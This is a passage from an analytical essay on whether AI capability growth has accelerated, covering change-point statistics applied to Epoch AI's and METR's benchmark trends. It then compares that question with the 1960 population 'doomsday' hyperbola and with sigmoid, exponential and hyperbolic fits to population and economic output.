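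If the analyst tries every date and keeps the best, the highest q exceeds 3.84 much more often. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews published tables of the thresholds that the highest q must exceed. For one changed parameter, a 5% false-alarm rate and a search that skips the first and last 15% of the record, the threshold is 8.68 in the corrected version of his tables.

That figure applies to a sudden jump in the level of a series. A bend costs less, because moving a bend by a few weeks hardly alters the fit, so the search contains fewer independent tests. The crossing formula of Robert Davies, which Gross and Vitells used in particle physics, gives the bar for this case. For evenly spaced measurements with white noise, it works out as

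P(highest q > c) ≤ P(q > c at one date) + (√3/π) ln((1 − ε)/ε) e^(−c/2),

where ε is the share of the record that the search skips at each end. With ε = 0.15 and c = 6.4, the two terms are 0.011 and 0.039, which add up to 5%. The bar for a bend is therefore about 6.4, compared with 8.7 for a jump and 3.84 for a date fixed in advance.

These bars assume a long record. An analyst with two dozen points can find the right bar by simulation:

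1. Fit a straight line to the real points and keep their dates.
2. Make an artificial series by adding random errors, as large as the real scatter, to that line.
3. Run the complete search on the artificial series and note the highest q.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The 500th highest value is the 5% bar.

The simulation has to repeat everything the analyst did. If the real series keeps only record-setting models, the artificial one should start with all releases and then drop those that set no record. If neighbouring errors in the real series resemble each other, the artificial errors should too, which raises the threshold for detecting a turning point. If the analyst tried several start dates or benchmarks, the simulation has to repeat that selection too.

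### Epoch AI's break in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change in the growth rate of the ECI, its combined benchmark score. It scored 149 AI models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record. It then tried 5,000 possible dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the data, and the best fit was 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, an increase of 85% that Epoch AI's headline gives as 90%. Using the same method, Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

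Epoch AI found that the bent line scored better than the straight one on both AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4). Removing the penalties from the AIC values gives q = 44.8 − 35.6 = 9.2. Because the size of the noise must also be estimated from the same 17 points, the threshold for this search rises to about 8.8, which the bend only just exceeds. With white noise, a search of this kind would find a bend this strong in about 4% of straight series, compared with 0.7% if Epoch AI had fixed the date beforehand. Around the bent line, the errors of neighbouring points have a correlation of about 0.2. If the true noise is correlated that much, which 17 points can't establish, the p-value rises to roughly 0.1.

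To check the result, Epoch AI drew 2,000 random samples of 17 points from its record, with repeats allowed. The bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. These percentages overstate the evidence, because each sample contains only about 11 different points, and the copies bias both criteria toward the more complicated curve. BIC is also a weak filter when the date of the bend is found by searching. By the same calculation as above, a bent line would score better on BIC in up to 17% of straight series of this length.

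Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty of the date separately, by repeatedly resampling its dataset, picking out the record-setters in each sample and refitting the bent line. The 90% interval for the break ran from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

Epoch AI's published scores show where this uncertainty comes from. Only five of the 17 records are from before 2024. Four of those came within 14 weeks, between December 2021 and March 2022, when the top score rose from 104 to 119. The confidence intervals for those four scores are 18 to 33 points wide, about as large as the whole rise up to the break. The fifth record is GPT-4, which scored 126 in March 2023. Over the following 13 months, the record rose by only 1.5 points.

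The twelve records since February 2024, by contrast, lie close to a straight line that climbs 16 points a year, with a typical error of 1.5 points. The evidence for a change of speed therefore depends on how we interpret the five earlier records. They could show slow, steady growth, as Epoch AI's bent line assumes, or a leap to GPT-4 followed by a pause while other developers caught up. In the second case, the growth since 2024 is a return to an earlier pace. Epoch AI's interval for the date of the break begins three days after the release of GPT-4.

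METR's data show a similar pattern. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* fitted a bent line to the record-setting time horizons, then refitted it several thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the points. The bent line still usually had a better BIC than a straight one. Half of the fitted dates for the bend fell between late February and early May 2024, but the earliest 5% fell at or before the start of 2023. The median was late April 2024, about half a year before the October date that Epoch AI found in the time horizons.

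The size of the speed-up is uncertain, like its date. Epoch AI estimated a 40% speed-up in time horizons, while the doubling times of seven and four months that Kwa and colleagues reported imply 75%.

### Detecting an acceleration in simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested how well the method behind the ECI can detect a known acceleration. They simulated AI models whose capability rose at a constant rate until a chosen date and then rose faster, while the difficulty of the simulated benchmarks kept rising at the original rate. Each model received scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers dropped scores below 5% or above 95%. They then estimated capabilities from the remaining scores, fitted a bent line to the record-setters, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break was a certain multiple of the slope before it.

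With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. Larger accelerations were not much easier to detect. Noise mattered most. Raising it from half to four times the standard level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

The method also raised many false alarms. In artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, someone who had put the chance of one at 50% should raise it to 72% after an alarm, and someone who had put it at 20% should raise it to 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations that need other evidence.

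On real data, their method put the break in April 2024 and found that growth was 1.95 times as fast afterward, just short of the twofold threshold for an alarm. Epoch AI's summary for general readers gives the detection time of two to three months but not the false alarm rate. It adds that real accelerations may be gradual, while the test looks for a single sharp break.

### Eight curves and four measures

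Comparing one straight line with one bent line leaves out every other shape. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 is a machine-learning benchmark that gives an AI model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

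The eight curves were:

- one straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others
- a line that may bend, with BIC deciding whether it does
- a line with an added logarithmic term, so that growth speeds up slowly
- a parabola
- a power law
- an exponential curve
- a hyperbola

Reasoning models work through a problem in a long series of written steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

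Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways. The first kept only the models that set a record. The second kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third was a daily series that repeats the best score so far until a model beats it. The fourth was a daily series that rises in a straight line from each record to the next, so that more frequent releases alone don't look like faster progress. This addresses part of the problem with running maximums, though an unusually lucky score still sets the record.

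Epoch AI used BIC only within the curve that may bend, and ranked the eight curves by how well they forecast. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this until the end of the series. To check how robust the ranking was, it reran the comparison without single points, or without blocks of a tenth of the days, and listed every curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

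Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did best on three of the four measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. This conclusion held across all four ways of preparing the data. Several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine the current growth rate.

On WeirdML V2, the single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for a test that allows so few attempts and no tools. It also points out that the series covers only about a year before the first reasoning models, so a change of speed would be hard to detect. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which developers can train on directly because a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped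 up as much.

The separate lines also avoid part of the problem of searching, because Epoch AI sorted the AI models by how they work instead of trying thousands of dates to find the best division. But it thought of that division after the records had begun to climb faster. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers also began to let models compute for longer on each question and to use much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The data can't separate the effects of these changes.

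### A fault that both measures may share

The ECI and the time horizon both show an acceleration in 2024, which makes the case for one look stronger. Gregory Lewis suggests that a shared error could explain this agreement, because the nature of the tests behind both measures changes as they get harder.

The ECI reduces each AI model's ability to a single number. In 2024 researchers published many new benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, at about the time developers were building models that excel at those things. If the mix of tests shifts toward what the newest models do best, a change in the kind of ability appears in the index as a faster rise in the amount. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, so they separate strong models from weak ones more sharply.

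METR's suite could have a similar seam. Its easiest tasks, about a quarter of the total, are mostly single short actions on a computer, and the rest are mostly longer tasks with many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 95% per step, that rises to 36%. A gain of five percentage points on single steps therefore adds 24 points on a 20-step task. Lewis notes that scores on the suite begin to rise faster at about 25%, roughly where the short actions run out. Steady improvement on single steps could produce that bend.

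Lewis also uses Epoch AI's own results as a check. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark with a fixed mix of tests, shows no acceleration. The mathematics index, which joins one older benchmark with a lower slope to several newer ones, seems to bend less than the ECI. Lewis does not regard this as conclusive. Epoch AI explains the WeirdML result by saying that developers never trained for the benchmark's unusual conditions. That explanation also fits, because WeirdML differs from the other measures in both its fixed mix of tests and its unusual conditions.

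In a related check, Ho and colleagues found little sign that AI developers were training for the test. They compared benchmarks on which developers publish their results with benchmarks on which they don't. AI models came out only 0.12 units more capable on the first group, about two months of progress at the current rate, and chance could explain the difference (average p = 0.22). But the check used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so it can't show whether older and newer tests measure the same thing. That would require tests hard enough for the models of 2026 and easy enough for those of 2022, and few benchmarks stay useful for that long.

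Lewis's objection is weaker for time horizons if we take them at face value. A model that finishes three times as many long tasks is more useful for long tasks, whether or not its skill at single steps improved any faster. The objection applies to the broader claim that AI progress sped up in general, and long-range forecasts depend on that claim.

### Reasoning models and the data since 2025

Epoch AI has since extended the ECI to August 2026. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year until early 2025. The first reasoning models scored nearly 7 points above any earlier model.

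However, the faster growth began before the first reasoning models came out. Non-reasoning models gained only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, up to February 2024. They then gained 11 points in the next twelve months, nearly as much as reasoning models gain in a year. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to that rise. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* also found that time horizons began growing faster before reasoning models. One commenter on the post suggested that developers were already using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at software. On this view, the training method changed the trend, and written reasoning came later.

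A bend can also appear when nothing speeds up. If two groups of AI models improve along separate straight lines, the best score follows the flatter line until the steeper one overtakes it, and then bends upward. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes the same effect in the revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic's share of it grew. If one company sells 90 units and grows 3.5-fold a year while another sells 10 and grows tenfold, their combined sales grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Combined sales can never grow faster than tenfold a year, however, so a forecast that extended the acceleration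 would eventually be far too high.

The best evidence that growth is faster than before 2024 comes from AI models that were not in Epoch AI's first analysis, which ended in December 2025. Extended to 9 June 2026, the bent line from that analysis predicts a top score of 163, while a single straight line through the same 17 points predicts 157. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that day, scored 162.5. Epoch AI had recalculated all the scores since its first analysis, but they are still comparable, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scores 130 and GPT-5 still scores 150. By early August, when the bent line predicted 165, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5.

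This success supports the faster rate since 2024 and is strong evidence against a single constant rate since 2021. It is weak evidence of when the rate changed, and it doesn't address Lewis's objection, because the newer models took the newer tests.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A second possible turning point came in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic was improving its AI models faster than before, and whether AI was the cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding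 Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the data also covered unreleased models.

METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's own version of the ECI. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

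This is a large claim because METR compared the past year with a period when progress was already fast. That baseline period starts in March 2024, about when Epoch AI's bend begins.

METR's estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included AI models from all developers. To explain that gap, METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's growth since then, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate covers only work with clearly specified answers, and METR is unsure how far it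 applies to other work.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough comparison for the whole industry. The record score rose by 12.8 points a year between September 2024 and October 2025, then by 18 points a year until the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is 1.4 times as fast, the same ratio METR found for all developers. There was no new record by early August, and measuring to that date lowers the rate to 15 points a year and the ratio to 1.2. Because moving the end date by eight weeks removes more than half of the apparent acceleration, the public scores don't yet settle whether the industry as a whole sped up again.

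METR had better evidence than the public scores, but much of it is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measurements and forecasts. METR could still state its overall conclusions and list what Anthropic had removed. It acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it.

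The hidden evidence matters most for working out what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that it did not come from faster growth in the computing power Anthropic used for training. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If that guess is right, the growth rate could keep rising as the models improve. The benchmark scores can't confirm it, because a better training method alone would produce the same curve.

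The estimate also has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. As AI models approach full marks on Anthropic's benchmarks, the scores will become a poorer guide to whether progress has changed speed again.

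## Curves that agree about the past: the population "doomsday" of 13 November 2026

Even when growth has clearly sped up, several curves may fit the past equally well and imply very different futures. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted one such curve to almost two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population that autumn was around 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026), and demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling birth rates instead.

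### A law in which larger populations grow faster

Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois. He and his two colleagues started from the equation

dN/dt = aN,

where N is the number of people and a is the growth rate. If a is constant, N grows exponentially. Biologists usually let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and space. The result is a sigmoid, which had described fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ from flies because they communicate and can cooperate against nature. More people would then mean better living conditions, so the growth rate would rise with N:

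a = a₀N^(1/k).

When the constant k is 1, this gives dN/dt = a₀N², and dividing by N² shows that 1/N falls at the constant speed a₀. Anything that falls at a constant speed reaches zero at a finite date, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. For any k, the solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k,

where t₀ is the date of infinity and K is another constant. If k is close to 1, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take 34 years, the one after that 17 and the third 8. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 67 years.

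The three authors found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, after discarding those that seemed to be copies of others. A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The curve typically differed from the population estimates by 7%. It reached infinity at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, or roughly between 2021 and 2032. The .87 corresponds to 13 November, which was von Foerster's 115th birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke. The 5.5-year margin was serious, but it covers only errors in the constants. It assumes that the curve has the right shape, and so excludes the possibility that population never reaches infinity.

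Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his own day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These errors are measured against the group's own predicted date, not against anything that had happened, so they don't show that forecasts were improving. Von Foerster and colleagues added that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last data point, which is true in calendar years. But the population doubled fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and their curve has it doubling infinitely many times in the remaining 4%.

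They also ran the formula backwards for fun. It gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age astronomers then estimated for the universe.

### The formula against the count

The next table compares the formula with real population, in billions. The real figures up to 1985 come from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). The third column shows a simple alternative that anyone could have calculated in 1960, constant growth at the 1950s average of 1.8% a year.

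| Year | Formula of 1960 | Constant growth at the 1950s rate | Real population | Real population compared with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 8% above |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 14% above |
| 1985 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 9% above |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 11% below |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 37% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 8.7 | 7.8 | 71% below |

For three decades the formula's main fault was that it forecast too few people. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two *Science* articles that revisited it in that period: James Serrin's *Is "Doomsday" on Target?* (1975) and Umpleby's own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). Population was 14% above the formula's forecast in 1975 and about 7% above it in 1987.

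Later authors disagree about when the formula failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the growing divergence to the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that accuracy began to falter only around 1993, and Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. These dates are consistent with the table, where population's lead over the formula stopped growing in the late 1970s and disappeared in the mid-1990s. An analyst who looked only at the size of the error would have seen the forecast improve through the 1980s, because the formula was rising too fast and catching up with a population whose growth had begun to slow.

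The constant-rate forecast, which assumed no acceleration, was more accurate than the formula in every year of the table. Some of this was luck, since growth first rose above the 1950s rate and later fell below it, and the two errors partly cancelled. Even so, the formula's good record after 1960 is weak evidence for its central idea that growth would keep accelerating, because the constant-rate forecast had a better record and the two differed by only a few hundred million people until about 1990.

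### Why growth turned

World population growth peaked in 1968 at about 2.1% a year. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining until doomsday, so it reached 2.1% only in 1980, then rose to 4% in 2002 and 14% in 2020. Even the fastest-growing countries have rarely grown by more than about 4% a year through births alone, so anyone could have worked out in 1960 that the curve had to fail by the early 2000s. It failed earlier because people started having fewer children.

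Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, thinks the formula matches the data remarkably well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century, but only because death rates, especially among children, were falling for much of that time (News.at, *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026*, 2026). Once few children died, further medical progress could add little to growth. Parents then had fewer children. In surveys, people almost everywhere say they want about two, and birth rates have fallen far enough that many countries expect their populations to shrink.

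Demographers call the whole process the demographic transition. *Human population growth and the demographic transition* explains that growth is close to zero before the transition starts, because high birth rates and high death rates roughly cancel, and close to zero again after it ends. The fast growth in between happens once. The economist Javier Birchenall, also quoted by News.at, thinks von Foerster's mathematics was sound but that he mistook a temporary change for a universal law. Birchenall warns against simply extrapolating today's falling birth rates too.

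Better data have also shortened the period in which the formula works. Von Foerster and colleagues applied it to two millennia. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted world population from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was at first exponential, with a doubling time of about 2,100 years, and then slowly accelerated. Population has followed a hyperbola only since about 1700, and that curve reaches infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the hyperbolic phase to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If that is right, the formula would describe only three centuries of growth with an unusual cause, and the earlier centuries that seemed to support it in 1960 would have followed a different pattern.

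In the twenty-first century the data depart from the hyperbola again, and Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak in 2030. The new curve is symmetrical about its peak, so extending it returns the population in 2060 to its 2000 level of about 6 billion, whereas demographers expect a peak near 10 billion later in the century. The curve and the demographers' projections agree about the past but differ by billions of people within a few decades.

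Earlier forecasters had made the opposite mistake. The biologist Raymond Pearl assumed that human populations always follow a sigmoid and estimated a ceiling for the world population. According to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, Pearl and others predicted a succession of ceilings, and population passed each one without pausing. After rejecting the 1960 formula, Willms also turned to curves that level off, and estimated a maximum population from a type with five adjustable parameters. Pearl's record is a reason to be cautious about such estimates. Fitting a curve with a ceiling always produces a number for the ceiling, even when the data contain little information about it.

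### A forecast or a warning

The paper's subtitle makes a conditional claim, that population will approach infinity on that date if it keeps growing as it had over the previous two thousand years. Within weeks, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe in the date and wanted to show that any population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble. Luis Rocha, who later discussed the paper with von Foerster, supports this account in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). Von Foerster was a founder of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, and Rocha thinks his larger point was that past data can't predict a system that adapts and regulates itself.

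The paper supports this reading in part. Its closing pages call for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady the way a thermostat holds temperature. In 1960, by the paper's estimate, this meant cutting the birth rate to about half, or a little more than two children per family. Its suggestions included heavy taxes on larger families. The birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*), though mostly because parents wanted fewer children.

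But the same paper also states that doomsday can be predicted to within about ten years, and that technology, having kept up with population for over 100 generations, would do so for at least three more. In 1962 the three published a follow-up called *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. A projection calculates what happens if a pattern continues, and a forecast also claims that it will continue. Von Foerster's projection was arithmetically correct, but the 24 data points could not justify a forecast, because the fall in birth rates that stopped the acceleration had not yet happened in most of the world.

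### When a sigmoid still looks exponential

Pearl's sigmoid and the exponential are hard to tell apart for a reason that applies to any growing quantity. Write L for the ceiling, and let x count the e-foldings from the sigmoid's midpoint, where it has reached half of L. An e-folding is the time in which exponential growth multiplies a quantity by e ≈ 2.72, or 1.44 doubling times. The sigmoid and the exponential that it follows at the start are

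S = L / (1 + e^(−x)) and E = L e^x,

so that E/S = 1 + e^x. Long before the midpoint, x is a large negative number, e^x is almost zero, and the curves coincide.

| Position | Sigmoid's share of its ceiling | Exponential is higher by | Sigmoid's growth rate, compared with its early rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 e-foldings before the midpoint | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 2 e-foldings before | 12% | 14% | 88% |
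| 1 e-folding before | 27% | 37% | 73% |
| Midpoint | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 e-folding after | 73% | 272% | 27% |

If measurements scatter by 7%, as the population estimates did, a gap of 5% is invisible. By the time the gap reaches 37%, growth has already slowed by more than a quarter, so ordinary noise hides the ceiling until the slowdown is under way. The ceiling is even harder to detect in practice, because the analyst doesn't know the true early growth rate, and an exponential fitted with a slightly lower rate stays closer to the data. On METR's chart of AI time horizons, a single point may be off by as much as 0.9 doublings, so one AI model's result would hardly reveal even the factor-of-two gap at the midpoint.

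The ceiling is even harder to estimate. Suppose that a quantity stands at 1 today and is following a sigmoid that will level off at 8.4. Another sigmoid with the same early growth levels off at 84. The first curve is only about 11% below the second today, and it was about 4% below one e-folding ago. Choosing between forecasts that differ tenfold in their final level therefore depends on a difference of about a tenth in the latest measurement and even smaller differences in earlier ones.

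Epidemics give forecasters many chances to try this, since total cases roughly follow a sigmoid and daily new cases peak near its midpoint. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted an epidemic model to Spain's first wave of COVID-19. Their model divides people into susceptible, infected and removed (recovered or dead), and adds a group in lockdown whom the virus can't reach. While cases were still rising, they could not use a slowdown in new infections to date the peak, or even to tell whether the lockdown was strong enough to bring the epidemic down. They could predict reliably only a short time ahead, and beyond that the range of possible outcomes widened extremely fast.

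Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise with artificial data that contained no errors, and the problem remained, so better case counts would not have solved it. In the growth phase, very different combinations of infection rate and lockdown strength produce nearly the same curve, and small differences between the curves grow exponentially afterward. They concluded that forecasters can give only probabilities for different outcomes. This result is about one family of models, but as with the two sigmoids above, the cause is that many parameter values fit the early data almost equally well.

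### The same curve fitted to world output

Up to 1973, world GDP followed an even steeper hyperbola than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fitted data from AD 1 to 1973 and found that GDP was inversely proportional to the square of the time left before the curve becomes infinite. With these data, von Foerster could have predicted an "economic doomsday" on Saturday 23 July 2005. On such a curve the annual growth rate is 2 divided by the years remaining, which gives 6% in 1973 and 36% in 2000. World output actually grew by less than 5% in 2000. The fit stops in 1973, close to the point where the economy left the curve, so its close agreement with the data partly reflects the choice of end date.

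David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, including the slower recent decades. His model also includes random shocks with lasting effects, so a bad century lowers output in all later ones. It therefore gives a range of dates instead of a single day, and in half of the simulated futures output reaches infinity by 2047. Roodman took this to mean that the human economy is unstable and that, if its long pattern continues, some kind of explosion in growth will follow, most plausibly through AI. He did not expect output to become infinite.

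The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) instead describes two million years of world output as a succession of exponential eras: hunting, farming and industry. Each era grew at a constant rate, about a hundred times as fast as the one before. A hyperbola and a series of exponentials can both pass close to the same few dozen estimates but give different forecasts. The doubling time keeps shrinking on a hyperbola, while on Hanson's curve it stays at its present 15 to 20 years or so until another era begins. If none begins by 2047, output that year would be about two to three times today's. Hanson tentatively suggested that a new era could start within a century and double output in days. He based this on two past transitions, about as little evidence as the two gaps between Kondratiev's price peaks.

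Ben Garfinkel objects in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the ancient data are too poor to show whether growth accelerated steadily or in a few jumps. Nobody measured world output before modern times. Economic historians usually estimate it by multiplying a guess at the population by an income per person that they assume stayed near subsistence. Published population estimates for 1 CE run from about 170 to 400 million, whereas the 1960 formula gives 95 million. Choosing between steady acceleration and jumps requires knowing how growth rates changed over thousands of years, and errors this large can hide a real change or create a false one.

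Garfinkel's objection doesn't change the fact that output clearly grew much faster in 1950 than in 1700, but it removes most of the support for a single law behind that acceleration. Without the ancient data points, the argument that growth will accelerate again depends on a mechanism. Population grew ever faster while more people produced more technology and more technology supported more people. This feedback ended when rising incomes no longer led people to have more children. Forecasts of faster-than-exponential progress through AI assume that it can resume, with machines that do research multiplying as the economy grows.

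## Choosing the curve for AI: exponential, faster or levelling off

Forecasters disagree about whether AI progress follows an exponential, a faster curve or a sigmoid, but most use the same evidence, METR's time horizons.

### Why METR chose the exponential

Kwa and colleagues analysed 11 leading AI models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted the models' time horizons closely (R² of at least 0.96 in every version of the analysis). A straight line and a hyperbola fitted poorly because the horizons ranged so widely, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet six years later. A straight line between those two points rises by about 10 minutes a year. It would give GPT-3, released in May 2020, a horizon of 12 minutes, when GPT-3 could only do tasks that take people seconds. The simplest hyperbola, which is inversely proportional to the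 time left before it reaches infinity, gives horizons that are too short. To pass through both points, it would have to be about a day away from infinity when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and it would give GPT-4 a horizon of 6 seconds, when METR measured several minutes.

Kwa and colleagues decided against more flexible curves because 11 points were too few to support them. One was a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows. It includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can never fit worse, and a better fit would be weak evidence for it. They also set aside a sigmoid, as METR still does on its website, because nobody can estimate the ceiling before growth slows, just as in the early weeks of an epidemic.

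Kwa and colleagues expected AI models to complete month-long software tasks around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval accounts for the choice of tasks and AI models and for random variation between runs, but not for doubt about the curve itself. They wrote that most of their uncertainty came from sources the interval leaves out, namely future changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work.

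### A sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025

Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted the sigmoid anyway. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used the 15 AI models that had led METR's chart, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Their curve was

h = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂)),

where h is the time horizon, d the release date and γ the ceiling. The best fit had its midpoint on 6 June 2025, so by this curve the fastest growth in minutes was already over. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Since the horizons are in minutes, these figures correspond to typical misses of 5 and 18 minutes.

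That comparison favours the sigmoid for reasons unrelated to future progress. Squared errors in minutes give nearly all the weight to the newest AI models. Suppose a curve is 10% off for GPT-5, whose horizon was 137 minutes, and tenfold off for GPT-2, giving it 20 seconds instead of 2. The squared errors are 188 and 0.09, so the 10% miss counts about 2,000 times as much as the tenfold one. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10% miss counts the same for every AI model, so its curve was not meant to minimise squared errors in minutes.

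The sigmoid also has three parameters, while the exponential has two, and it can imitate an exponential by putting its midpoint far in the future. It could hardly have lost, since it was fitted and scored on the same 15 points, with errors measured in minutes both times. Another of Ge and colleagues' results shows how much the fitting method matters. They tried a curve that multiplies two exponentials, which can come as close as one likes to METR's exponential by giving the second one almost no weight. Its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve, because they had fitted it to the individual test results instead of to the horizons in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they judged every curve in-sample, that their curves have more parameters and that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair.

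The fitted ceiling allows a better test. Ge and colleagues do not report it, but a sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint, which here falls in early June. METR measured 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released seven weeks before the midpoint, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released five weeks after it, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The midpoint value must therefore be roughly 100 minutes, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

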